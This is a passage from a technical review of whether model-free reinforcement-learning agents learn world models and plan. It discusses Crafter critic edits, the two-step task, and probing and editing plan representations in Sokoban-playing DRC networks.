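In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) draw a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it manages each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. It has no memory. Its training algorithm, PPO, uses two outputs, a policy that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward.

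The researchers edited single features of recorded states and checked how the critic's estimate changed. A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so they took 3,483 states from just before the agent's first diamond and made versions with every combination of diamond and pickaxe present or absent. The critic ranked the version with both highest in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. The same test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave 87.67%. The critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one 99.31% of the time. In 82.25% of cases, visible water added most to the estimate when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The corresponding figure for food was 83.24%.

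Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic which had only learned correlations would value a diamond with or without the pickaxe. But the combination of diamond and pickaxe is also correlated with reward, and a critic can learn that it usually comes just before a reward without predicting what happens when the agent swings the pickaxe. The study doesn't recover any next states from the critic. As the maze showed, values for a single reward function generally don't determine the dynamics in a world with randomness, such as Crafter.

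Some of their own findings seem to reflect the agent's habits more than the rules of its environment. The critic uses the inventory to gauge how much time has passed, so it predicts less reward when the agent carries more items. As a result, it usually gave stone a lower value when the agent had a wooden pickaxe than when it didn't, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone.

They also found that 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, and suggest that the agent recognized its health was about to decline. But lava ends the episode without a penalty, while each lost point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, so a purely reactive policy would also learn to walk into lava by trial and error. A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not do this.

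The results come from one training run, and they show that the critic's values respond to the rules of the game, often in detail. In PPO, the critic's estimates help train the policy but don't choose the actions, so even a perfect world model inside the critic would not show that the agent uses one when it acts.

### Containing a model and using one

The theorems have the same gap. An engineer who knows that the slide succeeds 30% of the time could work out the right light for every either-or goal and write the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its answers in this table would satisfy the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues, and an experimenter would recover the 0.3 from its lights. But the table contains only a list of lights. The engineer did the predicting beforehand, and nothing in the robot predicts where it will stop.

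The best objection to this example is that no network could store the table, because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A network that handles all of them must therefore calculate its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a decent argument about very general agents, but it assumes that the network's size is limited, which the theorems don't. It also applies only to agents that are competent at an enormous range of goals, whereas the proof needs only one goal for each value of $k$ per transition.

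Less charitably, each either-or goal is a question about a transition probability, which the agent answers with its first action. Assuming that an agent does well on these goals is then more or less assuming that it answers questions about the dynamics correctly, so it is not surprising that you can read off the answers. The blind agent that wanders at random after flashing its light is an especially clear example. Richens and colleagues do expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough, and their experiments worked with agents that failed some goals completely. But robots are not normally trained on goals like hitting a target at most 49 times out of 100.

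Another worry is that the recovered model comes from the extraction procedure, just as a powerful probe can do the inference itself. The procedure of Richens and colleagues answers this well, because it has no trained parts and applies the same fixed steps to every agent and environment. The experimenter supplies a list of states and actions, but no information about how actions change the state.

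P-learning does have trained parts. But if only one set of dynamics is consistent with the agent's values, the recovered model can't be an artifact of that training, because any other model would contradict the values. Where several sets of dynamics fit, the formula for $P_\infty$ shows that the starting guess determines whatever the values leave open.

The uniqueness theorems don't cover the Reacher result, because four targets are far fewer than they require. The extracted model is a neural network, and its bias toward smooth functions may have filled some gaps with plausible physics. But if the model's accuracy came only from the extraction method, it wouldn't depend on the quality of the agent. Letcher and colleagues used the same method on agents with networks of many sizes and found that better agents had better models, with a rank correlation of $-0.98$ between an agent's reward and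 its model's error.

The information does come from the agent, at least mostly, but the agent never carried out the inversion that made it usable. Letcher and colleagues' planning algorithm worked out how to reach the target speeds, using a model that their other algorithm had extracted, though they describe this success on unseen goals as a hidden ability of the agent to generalize. The original agent supplied the data and had only ever pursued four fingertip positions. An agent that planned with its own model would need to carry out these steps, or something equivalent, internally. Bush and colleagues report finding transition models inside a network that plays Sokoban, a different kind of evidence that a later section examines.

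### A policy trained for one task

The policies that started this dispute mostly learn a single task under varied physics. The braking robot, which learns to stop on a mark on floors of random friction, misses most of the conditions:

| Condition | Braking robot |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state | No, friction is hidden |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Not if friction is part of the state, since no action turns wax into rubber |
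| The dynamics stay the same | Only within an episode |
| There are finitely many states | Only after rounding positions and speeds |
| The agent is good at long goals with alternatives | Training never included any |
| The agent has values for several goals | It has one reward function |

Some of these are easy to repair. An experimenter can hold the floor fixed, let the robot tap its brakes until it has a good friction estimate, and treat the rest of the episode as a fully observed environment. The lack of varied goals is the serious problem. Many robots accept a range of targets, like the arm that Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck to different places on a table, but "get the puck there eventually" has only one step, so the bound for long goals gives no information. The theorem about myopic agents doesn't apply because the arm has plenty of time. The best available results for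 this middle case are those on values for several goals, and they don't cover hidden parameters.

Many different environments would have produced the linear controller in the previous section, but this doesn't contradict any of these theorems, because the controller had only one goal.

Training under varied friction requires a robot to adapt to new environments rather than new goals, a distinction that Richens and colleagues draw. They argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They also cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024), that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This result doesn't show that the friction-trained robot has such a model, because one varying number in one task is a very small set of changes, and the robot can handle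 all of them with a formula for when to brake.

Nayebi's memory theorem comes closest to the robot's situation, since it allows hidden parameters and doesn't require long goals. Its tasks are bets rather than braking, but the same reasoning applies. If the right braking point on wax is badly wrong on rubber, and the two floors look the same on camera, then a robot that stops accurately on both must remember something that distinguishes them. It need not remember other differences between the floors, such as how they affect steering.

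## Behavioural experiments that look for planning from outside

Animal psychologists faced the problem of detecting planning from behaviour long before anyone trained a neural network. A rat that turns left towards food may expect to find the food there, or it may just be repeating a turn that was rewarded before. To tell these apart, psychologists design situations in which the two kinds of rat would act differently. Researchers have since given some of these tests to artificial agents and added new ones. Each test relies on an assumption about what a reactive policy can't do, so passing it is good evidence of planning only if that assumption is true.

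### Common and rare outcomes

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced what is now called the two-step task and gave it to 17 people. On each trial, a person chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option B did the reverse. On each screen, the person chose again between two options that paid out money with different probabilities. These probabilities drifted slowly over the 201 trials, but the 70/30 split never changed.

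The most informative trials are the ones where a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose you choose left, land on blue, and win. If you simply repeat whatever came before a reward, you are now more likely to choose left. If you use the 70/30 split to evaluate the options by where they lead, you calculate

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.7\,V(\text{pink}) + 0.3\,V(\text{blue}), \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.3\,V(\text{pink}) + 0.7\,V(\text{blue}),$$

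where $V$ is the payout you expect from each screen. If both screens started at 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, left is worth 0.53 and right is worth 0.57, so you switch to right.

| Last trial | Repeats what paid off | Evaluates where options lead |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
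| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

Daw and colleagues call these strategies model-free and model-based. Here the terms describe how a subject chooses, whereas "model-free agent" elsewhere in this report refers to the training procedure. Their subjects used both strategies. Reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median subject gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones.

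Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, used a standard model-free algorithm to train a small recurrent network on a version of the task with a 75/25 split and no second choice. At the start of each ten-trial episode, the simulator randomly picked one screen to pay out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new episode only through its memory.

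The network's choices followed the right-hand column of the table, which the researchers describe as a "perfectly model-based profile". They call this surprising because model-free training had produced behaviour that neuroscientists normally attribute to planning. They also warn that other interpretations are possible.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already simulated several agents that produce the planner's pattern without planning. Their simplified task had an 80/20 split, no second choice, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swapped screens from time to time.

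One of Akam and colleagues' agents ignored the transitions and strengthened whichever option had been rewarded. In the standard analysis, it still appeared to respond differently to rewards after rare and common transitions. The agent was more likely to choose the better option when it already strongly preferred it, and that option was more likely to lead to a common transition and a reward. It therefore tended to repeat its choice after such trials because of a preference it had before the trial. The researchers confirmed that adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this artefact.

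Wang and colleagues used the conventional analysis on a task with similarly uneven payouts, so the artefact may have contributed to their result. I doubt the artefact explains the whole result, because this agent would also tend to repeat a choice after a rare reward.

The more serious problem is that the task has a hidden parameter, namely which screen currently gives more reward. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent learns fixed responses to the last trial. It chooses left after a reward on pink or a failure on blue, and right after a reward on blue or a failure on pink. These responses produce every entry in the planner's column. Another agent, "latent-state", uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about which screen is better and makes a fixed choice for each screen. It received as much reward as the planner.

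For Wang and colleagues' version, you can work out the best possible policy by hand. Keep a count $c$, add 1 for each reward on pink or failure on blue, and subtract 1 for each reward on blue or failure on pink. The odds that pink is the better screen are then $9^c$ to one. Either screen is equally informative, so there is no reason to explore, and the best policy is to choose left when $c$ is positive and right when it is negative. A planner would calculate

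$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = 0.5\,\big(V(\text{pink}) - V(\text{blue})\big),$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is. The counting policy and the planner therefore agree on every trial (except for ties), just as the two controllers in the linear example did. The network had plenty of practice in which to learn the count, and Akam and colleagues warn that such strategies are a particular risk with over-trained subjects.

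Better statistics can separate some of these agents. The reward-as-cue agent responds only to the last trial, while the planner is also influenced by earlier ones. The latent-state agent is influenced by earlier trials too, but Akam and colleagues could still distinguish it from the planner by fitting both models to the choices and seeing which fitted better. That worked because they had simulated the data from one of the candidate models, whereas a trained network may match neither.

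Another approach is to change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* sometimes reversed the transitions, so that left began to lead mostly to blue. A fixed link between the better screen and the better option then stops working. But a network trained with reversals could keep a second count, of which option leads where, and choose left when the two counts have the same sign. In a task this small, that rule contains nearly everything a planner would need to know, and the choices alone can't show whether the network calculates $Q$ for each option.

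Planning also gave no advantage in Akam and colleagues' simulations of the original task, where the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the agent that ignored transitions won on 55.8%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found no advantage either. In the simplified task, planning does win more often (64.9% against 59.4%), but tracking the better screen wins just as often.

### Sokoban without a built-in planner

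The two-step task is so small that planning in it is not much of an achievement. Sokoban is much harder. The player has to push each box in a walled grid onto a target and can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on random Sokoban levels with four boxes. Their best network, DRC, has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its design includes no procedure for simulation or search.

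In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez et al. (2019) take a behaviourist approach and list three things a planning agent should do: generalize to new situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. It probably shouldn't for someone who only cares about performance. But because these tests only measure behaviour, they can't distinguish a network that compares predicted outcomes from one that gets the same answers some other way, which is the question here.

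On new levels of the same difficulty as in training, DRC did better than every alternative they tried:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Deep feedforward network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Network with built-in forward simulation | 21% | 84% |
| Ordinary LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% |
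| Network with a built-in search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Network with built-in dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The networks with planning machinery built in did worse than plain feedforward networks, which have no memory at all. So a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning. (A deep feedforward network could in principle look a few moves ahead within its layers, but nobody would infer that from 96%.)

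The evidence on generalization is stronger. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between success on training levels and on new levels was 6.5% for the full DRC and 33.5% for a version with one layer and one pass. With seven boxes instead of four, success fell by 3.5% for the full DRC and 18.5% for the small one. In earlier work, it fell by 34% for the network with built-in simulation.

This rules out memorizing levels, but it doesn't show that the network searches. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every square, so anything it learns about a box in one corner carries over to the other corners, and to a fifth or sixth box. The small DRC has this property too and generalized much worse, so extra layers or extra passes must help. When Guez and colleagues trained the networks to copy an expert player's moves, the larger one again generalized better. They attribute generalization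 to the architecture and the data, and I agree. But an architecture that is good at recognizing patterns on a grid would help a reactive policy as well as a planner.

### More time before the first move

The most interesting of the three tests gives the agent thinking steps, which are extra time steps in which it can compute but the situation does not change. Guez and colleagues blocked the agent's actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the ordinary LSTM did not improve.

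In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so waiting gives the agent no new information. The improvement from waiting must therefore come from further computation on the same observation. The same improvement would be harder to interpret in a task with hidden friction, where a robot that waits might be averaging out sensor noise.

The medium set contains only levels that a small DRC failed ten times in a row when its memory was wiped before every move. Carrying computation over from one step to the next is likely to help on these levels, so the 5% is not what you'd expect on typical levels.

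Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and measured this effect in more detail. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16. They also compared eight thinking steps with none at different stages of training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that it stayed level on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network had become better at choosing when to use extra time on medium levels, so the added thinking steps helped less.

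The agent does seem to take its time. On some levels it walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which the researchers call pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of them starting in the first five moves. Several experiments suggest that most cycles aren't accidents:

- Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
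- When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Thirty moves is the median length of a solution on the training levels.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still, at a lower penalty than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more the agent used it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles (including standing still) stayed roughly constant.

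The reward explains why training would produce this pacing. The agent loses 0.1 for each step and gains 10 for finishing a level, so a six-step delay increases its expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The real threshold is lower, since a stuck agent keeps losing 0.1 per step until time runs out. Model-free training can reinforce walking in a circle on difficult-looking levels just as it reinforces any other action. The pacing shows that delay helps the network, and that the network has learned roughly when it helps.

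The agent may be running a search, since a longer search finds better moves. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions. The agent solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which looks greedy.

There are at least two other explanations. The network's memory starts out blank, and it may need several passes to relate a box to distant walls and targets. The extra passes would then help it recognize a bad push without predicting where any push leads. Or the network may build a single plan and improve it step by step, without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards something like this, with low confidence, partly because the benefit of thinking steps didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level. This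 counts against a search that resembles A*, but a network that has learned to judge positions well might search very different ones.

The results with thinking steps at least rule out a policy that finishes all its work in one pass. Learning more requires looking at what changes inside the network while it waits, which the next section covers.

### Foraging in a world the agent mostly can't see

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, study ForageWorld, a two-dimensional survival game that has a hidden layout, like a maze, and also involves long-term choices. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of the 96 by 96 grid. Cows provide food but run out locally, lakes provide unlimited water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent earns 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one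 that falls below. The simulator generates a new map for every episode.

The researchers trained recurrent networks with a model-free algorithm and then studied them as a biologist would study an animal. In a new arena, the agents first moved in loops that spiralled outwards from the starting point, then began returning to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse. The paper describes this as "planning-like behavior" that emerges without explicit world models.

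The return trips are good evidence of memory, much like the blind navigation agents' shortcuts. But an agent with a reactive policy could make them too, by remembering where each patch is, how much it has eaten there and whether predators were about, then heading for the patch with the best combination. It would be comparing patches by what it remembers, without predicting what would happen on arrival. The optimal slot-machine player of Mikulik and colleagues makes the same kind of comparison.

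The analysis of choices also has a weakness. The researchers place each choice 50 steps before the agent eats at a patch, so if the agent sets off for one patch but comes across another on the way and eats there, the second counts as its choice.

Not all of the agents' memory emerged from reward. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its own position relative to the start. Without this extra signal, agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The reward curves alone didn't explain the difference, which the researchers attributed to the agents' inability to predict their own position. This means the agents didn't reliably learn from reward alone where they were, which a planner would need to know.

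To measure what they call the planning horizon, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fit linear decoders that use the agent's memory to predict where it will be some number of steps later. They compare the decoders' errors with those from guessing an average displacement. As with the decoding of future events in OpenAI Five, low errors may only reflect how predictable the agent is, and this baseline is too weak to rule that out.

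### Acting with the sensors off

An agent that keeps acting sensibly when it can't see must be filling in the missing observations. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) used this idea to make prediction emerge from reward. At each time step, the agent saw the real environment only with probability $p$. Otherwise, it saw the output of a second network, which received the previous observation and the agent's last action. Both networks were trained together to earn reward, and the second was never trained to make accurate predictions.

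They tested this on a cart that has to swing a pole up and balance it by moving back and forth. The agent solved the task when it saw only 10% of the real frames on average, and solved it half the time at 5%. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a network of this kind learned roughly how the view shifts when the agent moves.

To see how good the pole model was, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real task. The best of these swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. In one learned model, the pole came to rest at a slant. The best models came from agents that saw around 3 to 5% of frames. Agents that saw much more didn't need a model and didn't learn one. Freeman and colleagues conclude that a model can be quite wrong and still be useful, as long as it is wrong in the right way. For the easier task of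 keeping an upright pole balanced, they found that a controller designed for randomly chosen, incorrect physics often worked on the real pole.

The second network at least approximately satisfies the prediction claim. It takes an action and returns the next observation, and because the researchers could train new policies in it, it must respond somewhat sensibly to actions the original agent wouldn't have taken. But the agent only gives the network the action it has just chosen, so the agent doesn't look ahead. It does the prediction half of a belief update, like the filter that tracked the robot's position on its mark.

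The design also includes a place for a model, because the second network has to output something shaped like an observation. An ordinary recurrent policy has no such component, so surviving a blackout is weaker evidence that it has a model. Suppose the braking robot is on wax, where it needs 1 metre to stop, and its camera fails 3 metres from the mark. At 2 metres per second, it only has to wait one second and lock its wheels. A learned timer could do this without any part of the robot representing its changing position. If the experimenter nudged the robot's speed during the blackout and let it feel the change, a robot using the timer would brake at the wrong moment, but one that updated its position would not. Passing this test would still only show that the robot can predict its position under its actual motion.

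### Changing what the agent should want

The classic test of planning in animals is outcome devaluation. In the standard version, described by Akam and colleagues, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and another lever for a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, the animal returns to the levers, which no longer deliver food. An animal that knows which lever produces which flavour should avoid the lever for the unpleasant one, while an animal that only remembers that both levers produced food should press them equally. Animals typically avoid the lever after moderate training, but can keep pressing it after extended training, when the behaviour has become a habit.

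This is one kind of revaluation test, which changes the goal or the consequences of actions after training and checks whether behaviour adjusts at once. It is stricter than the other tests in this section because old habits should lead to the wrong actions. Daw and colleagues describe their two-step task as an extension of it, with payouts that change continually instead of once.

An agent can pass some of these tests by storing predictions instead of making them. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, explains a method called the successor representation. During training, the agent learns a table $M$, where $M(s, s')$ is how often it expects to visit state $s'$ after being in $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

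$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, r(s').$$

Suppose a fork in a maze leads left to cheese, with an entry of 0.9 in the table, and right to nuts, with an entry of 0.8. If both foods are worth 1, the agent goes left. If cheese becomes worthless, the value of going left drops to 0 and the agent immediately goes right, without simulating either path.

In simulations, Jensen moved the goal and gave an agent like this the new rewards. It adapted quickly, as a planner did, while an ordinary value-learning agent did not. The agent still used a one-step model to work out which state each move led to, but an agent that stores a separate table for each action doesn't need that model.

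The method breaks down when the best response requires new habits. In another of Jensen's examples, an agent had learned to go right for a medium reward, and its habit on the left side was to head for a small reward at the top. When he put a large reward at the bottom left, the table still gave going left almost no chance of ending there, so the agent kept going right. A planner with an accurate map would have found the large reward. The table is also wrong if the paths change. Jensen notes that people adapt more easily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which fits the successor representation.

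Trained networks can pass in a much simpler way. If the goal varies during training and the policy receives it as an input, a new goal is only a new input value. A braking robot that has trained with marks all over the hall will stop on a newly placed mark using the same formula as before. If the new goal lies between ones it has practised with, a smooth network can often interpolate. The same goes for dynamics. A robot that has trained on floors of random friction will respond to a newly waxed floor as soon as it has tapped its brakes, because it learned to estimate friction and adjust.

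A network can learn to pass a devaluation test by habit. If it is trained on thousands of episodes in which one flavour, chosen at random, becomes harmful, it could learn to remember the harmful flavour and have a fixed response to each possibility. This is essentially what happens in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the better screen changes with every episode. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence of planning in such a network than in a rat facing its first devaluation.

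A revaluation test on a network is therefore informative only to the extent that the change differs from everything in training. Peng and colleagues randomize training to make that difference as small as possible, because engineers want robots that are prepared for whatever they encounter.

Failing the test is ambiguous too. A rat can learn that a flavour makes it ill, but a network with frozen weights can respond to a change in rewards only if its inputs reflect that change. The Sokoban agents receive a picture of the board and no description of the rewards. If the experimenter decided that boxes should now go in the corners, the agents would keep pushing them onto targets. A network that searched for the best way to push boxes onto targets would fail as badly as a purely reactive one.

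## Experiments inside networks that search in Sokoban and chess

Thinking steps help the Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues, but behaviour alone can't show what the agents compute during them. Bush and colleagues looked inside one of these networks, and a second team later traced much of the mechanism to individual weights. Other researchers have done similar work on a chess network. These studies come closer than anything described so far to showing lookahead inside a network with no built-in search procedure, but they rely on features of board games that a robot on an unknown floor doesn't have.

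### A network with the board in its memory

Bush and colleagues used a deterministic version of Sokoban, played on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

Each of DRC's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update the numbers for a square, a layer combines them with the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares, using the same weights for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, for nine updates in total, and carries the stored numbers over to the next move. Bush and colleagues trained the network with a standard model-free algorithm for 250 million steps.

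The designers chose this layout, so it isn't surprising that the numbers at one position hold information about the matching square. But the designers didn't choose what that information would be.

### Future moves, square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner with this kind of memory would represent its plan square by square, so they looked for two features of each square. The "agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or, if the event will not happen, "never".

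Suppose a box stands two squares to the left of a target in an open row, and the agent is about to push it straight onto the target. The box's square and the next one both have the push-direction label "right". After the first push, the label on the box's old square changes to "never". These labels depend on what the agent does later, so an experimenter can fill them in only after the episode ends.

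For each square, the main probe takes only the 32 numbers that one layer stores there and multiplies them by fitted weights, 160 in all. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new levels. Most squares have the label "never", so the team used macro F1, which weights all five labels equally and doesn't reward a probe for always predicting "never". In every layer, probes on the memory scored much higher than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a lot and the memory probes hardly at all, so the network stores most of the information about a square at that square.

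The raw-board baseline is weak because a probe given only one square of the board, or nine, has no information about the other walls and targets. The result is convincing mainly because the successful probe is so limited. A flexible probe can calculate a reactive agent's future from its present state, as it could with the robot's braking time, but a weighted sum of 32 numbers can't solve a Sokoban level. If it can predict a push that is many moves away, the network must have computed most of the answer. The network might have done so by recognizing familiar layouts instead of trying out moves, and a probe can't distinguish between the two.

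### Plans that change while the agent waits

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, most of the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths often had mistakes, more in the agent's own path than in the boxes' paths, but later passes usually corrected them.

To measure this, they held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and applied the probes after each pass. Over these passes, the decoded plans in all three layers predicted what the agent went on to do more accurately. This is consistent with search, but also with the rival explanation of thinking steps, that the network is slowly relating each box to distant walls and targets.

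Another set of levels shows what the extra passes achieve. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target sits in the entrance, with a box beside it and the agent next to that box. The tempting first move, pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target, seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. There were 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor without thinking steps, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with the longest.

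In the decoded examples, a path grew backwards from the far box during the thinking steps, and the plan for the nearby box changed when the path reached the entrance. The signal is therefore a route that the agent will have to walk, and its arrival changes the first move. The timing alone doesn't prove much, because any signal that moves a few squares per pass would take longer to travel down a longer corridor.

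The other signs of plans being tried and revised are qualitative and come from hand-built levels, with arrows decoded at successive passes or steps. In one level, the arrows first lead from a box down a corridor to a target. Pushing the box that way would block the corridor and keep the agent from reaching the side of the box it needs to push from next. A few passes later, the arrows show a longer route. In other levels, the arrows from two boxes first lead to the same target, and then those from one box lead to a different target.

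| Sign of planning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decoded plans improve over 15 extra passes | Measured over 1,000 episodes |
| Longer corridors need more thinking steps | Measured on 80 levels per length |
| A route that can't work gives way to a longer one | Five examples |
| Two boxes heading for one target get separate targets | Five examples |
| A new wall appears and the plan goes round it | Five examples |
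| A wall disappears and the plan takes the shortcut | Three of five examples |
| Arrows join boxes to targets on a board with no agent | Five examples |

The examples show that these things can happen, but not how often. The frequency matters because Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it evaluates its plans, and their evidence for evaluation comes mostly from these pictures.

The most surprising results come from boards without an agent. The probes were trained to predict what the agent would do, yet the network still forms routes for the boxes when there is no agent to push them. This suggests that it connects boxes to targets rather than predicting its own usual behavior. On some of these boards, the plan later disappeared, and nobody knows why.

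### Pushing the agent onto the longer route

To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for each label $k$, and they added it to the numbers stored at a square:

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Adding the vector for "right" should make the network represent that square as one where the agent will push right.

The experimenters used two sets of 200 levels, each consisting of 25 hand-made levels in eight orientations. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The experimenters added the "never" vector along the short route and one direction vector at the start of the long route, and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route.

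| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well. In the third layer, vectors from five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% on the agent's path, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have worked on more than 60% of the levels. Any strong enough disturbance may spoil the short path, leaving only the long one. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where the success rate was 80.6%, against 4.1% for random vectors.

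The experimenters blocked one route and supplied a single arrow for the other, longer one. In the examples they show, the network then filled in the rest of the long route. The decoded activity therefore counts as a plan representation, since it encodes actions several steps ahead and steers the agent. The edits don't show how the network normally chooses between routes, because they blocked the preferred one.

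Bush and colleagues also found that the plans become decodable at about the same stage of training as the agent starts to benefit from thinking steps. The two were strongly correlated across network snapshots from the first 50 million training steps. This is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together early in training.

### How the plans grow

These experiments show plans growing, but not what makes them grow. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism by analyzing the weights of another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps.

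They found they could read the plan without probes. The network stores 96 numbers per square, 32 in each layer, and they inspected what each "channel" does across the whole board. They classed 59 of them as path channels. For example, a high value in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes from the same square in different directions at different times. Of the other 37 channels, 21 have no clear meaning and the rest hold target positions or the immediate next move.

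To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored values in a group of channels, so the network had to recalculate them from the current board and the rest of its channels. Wiping the path channels cut the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

They also edited channels to change the agent's next move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% when they used probe vectors. It worked 53.2% of the time with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. These figures are for single moves, so they can't be compared with the success rates for whole routes.

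The weights that connect neighbouring squares extend the paths. A simplified version with one row and one channel shows how. Say there is a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, and $r(x)$ is the value of the box-right channel at square $x$. In each round of updating,

$$r(x) \leftarrow f\big(\alpha\, r(x-1) + \beta\, r(x+1) + u(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights, $f$ keeps the result between $-1$ and $1$, and $u(x)$ depends on what is on the board near square $x$.

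1. At the start, $u$ is positive on square 2, where the box is, and on square 5, because a push to the right from there puts a box on the target. The network marks these two squares.
2. The $\alpha$ term extends the path forwards from the box. A box pushed right from square 2 arrives on square 3, so square 3 gets a mark.
3. The $\beta$ term extends the path backwards from the target. A box that leaves square 5 could have arrived from square 4, so square 4 gets a mark too.
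4. Squares 2 to 5 now form a complete route. The same terms would spill over onto the target and the square behind the box, but $u$ is negative there and stops them.

Other weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets routes turn corners. These weights are smaller, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it.

Walls put negative values into the channels, and the same weights carry these back along the path that led to the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20 by 20 board. A path grew backwards from the target, went up at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The negative values then travelled back, weakening the upward branch, and the path took the other branch, which led to the box. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through it.

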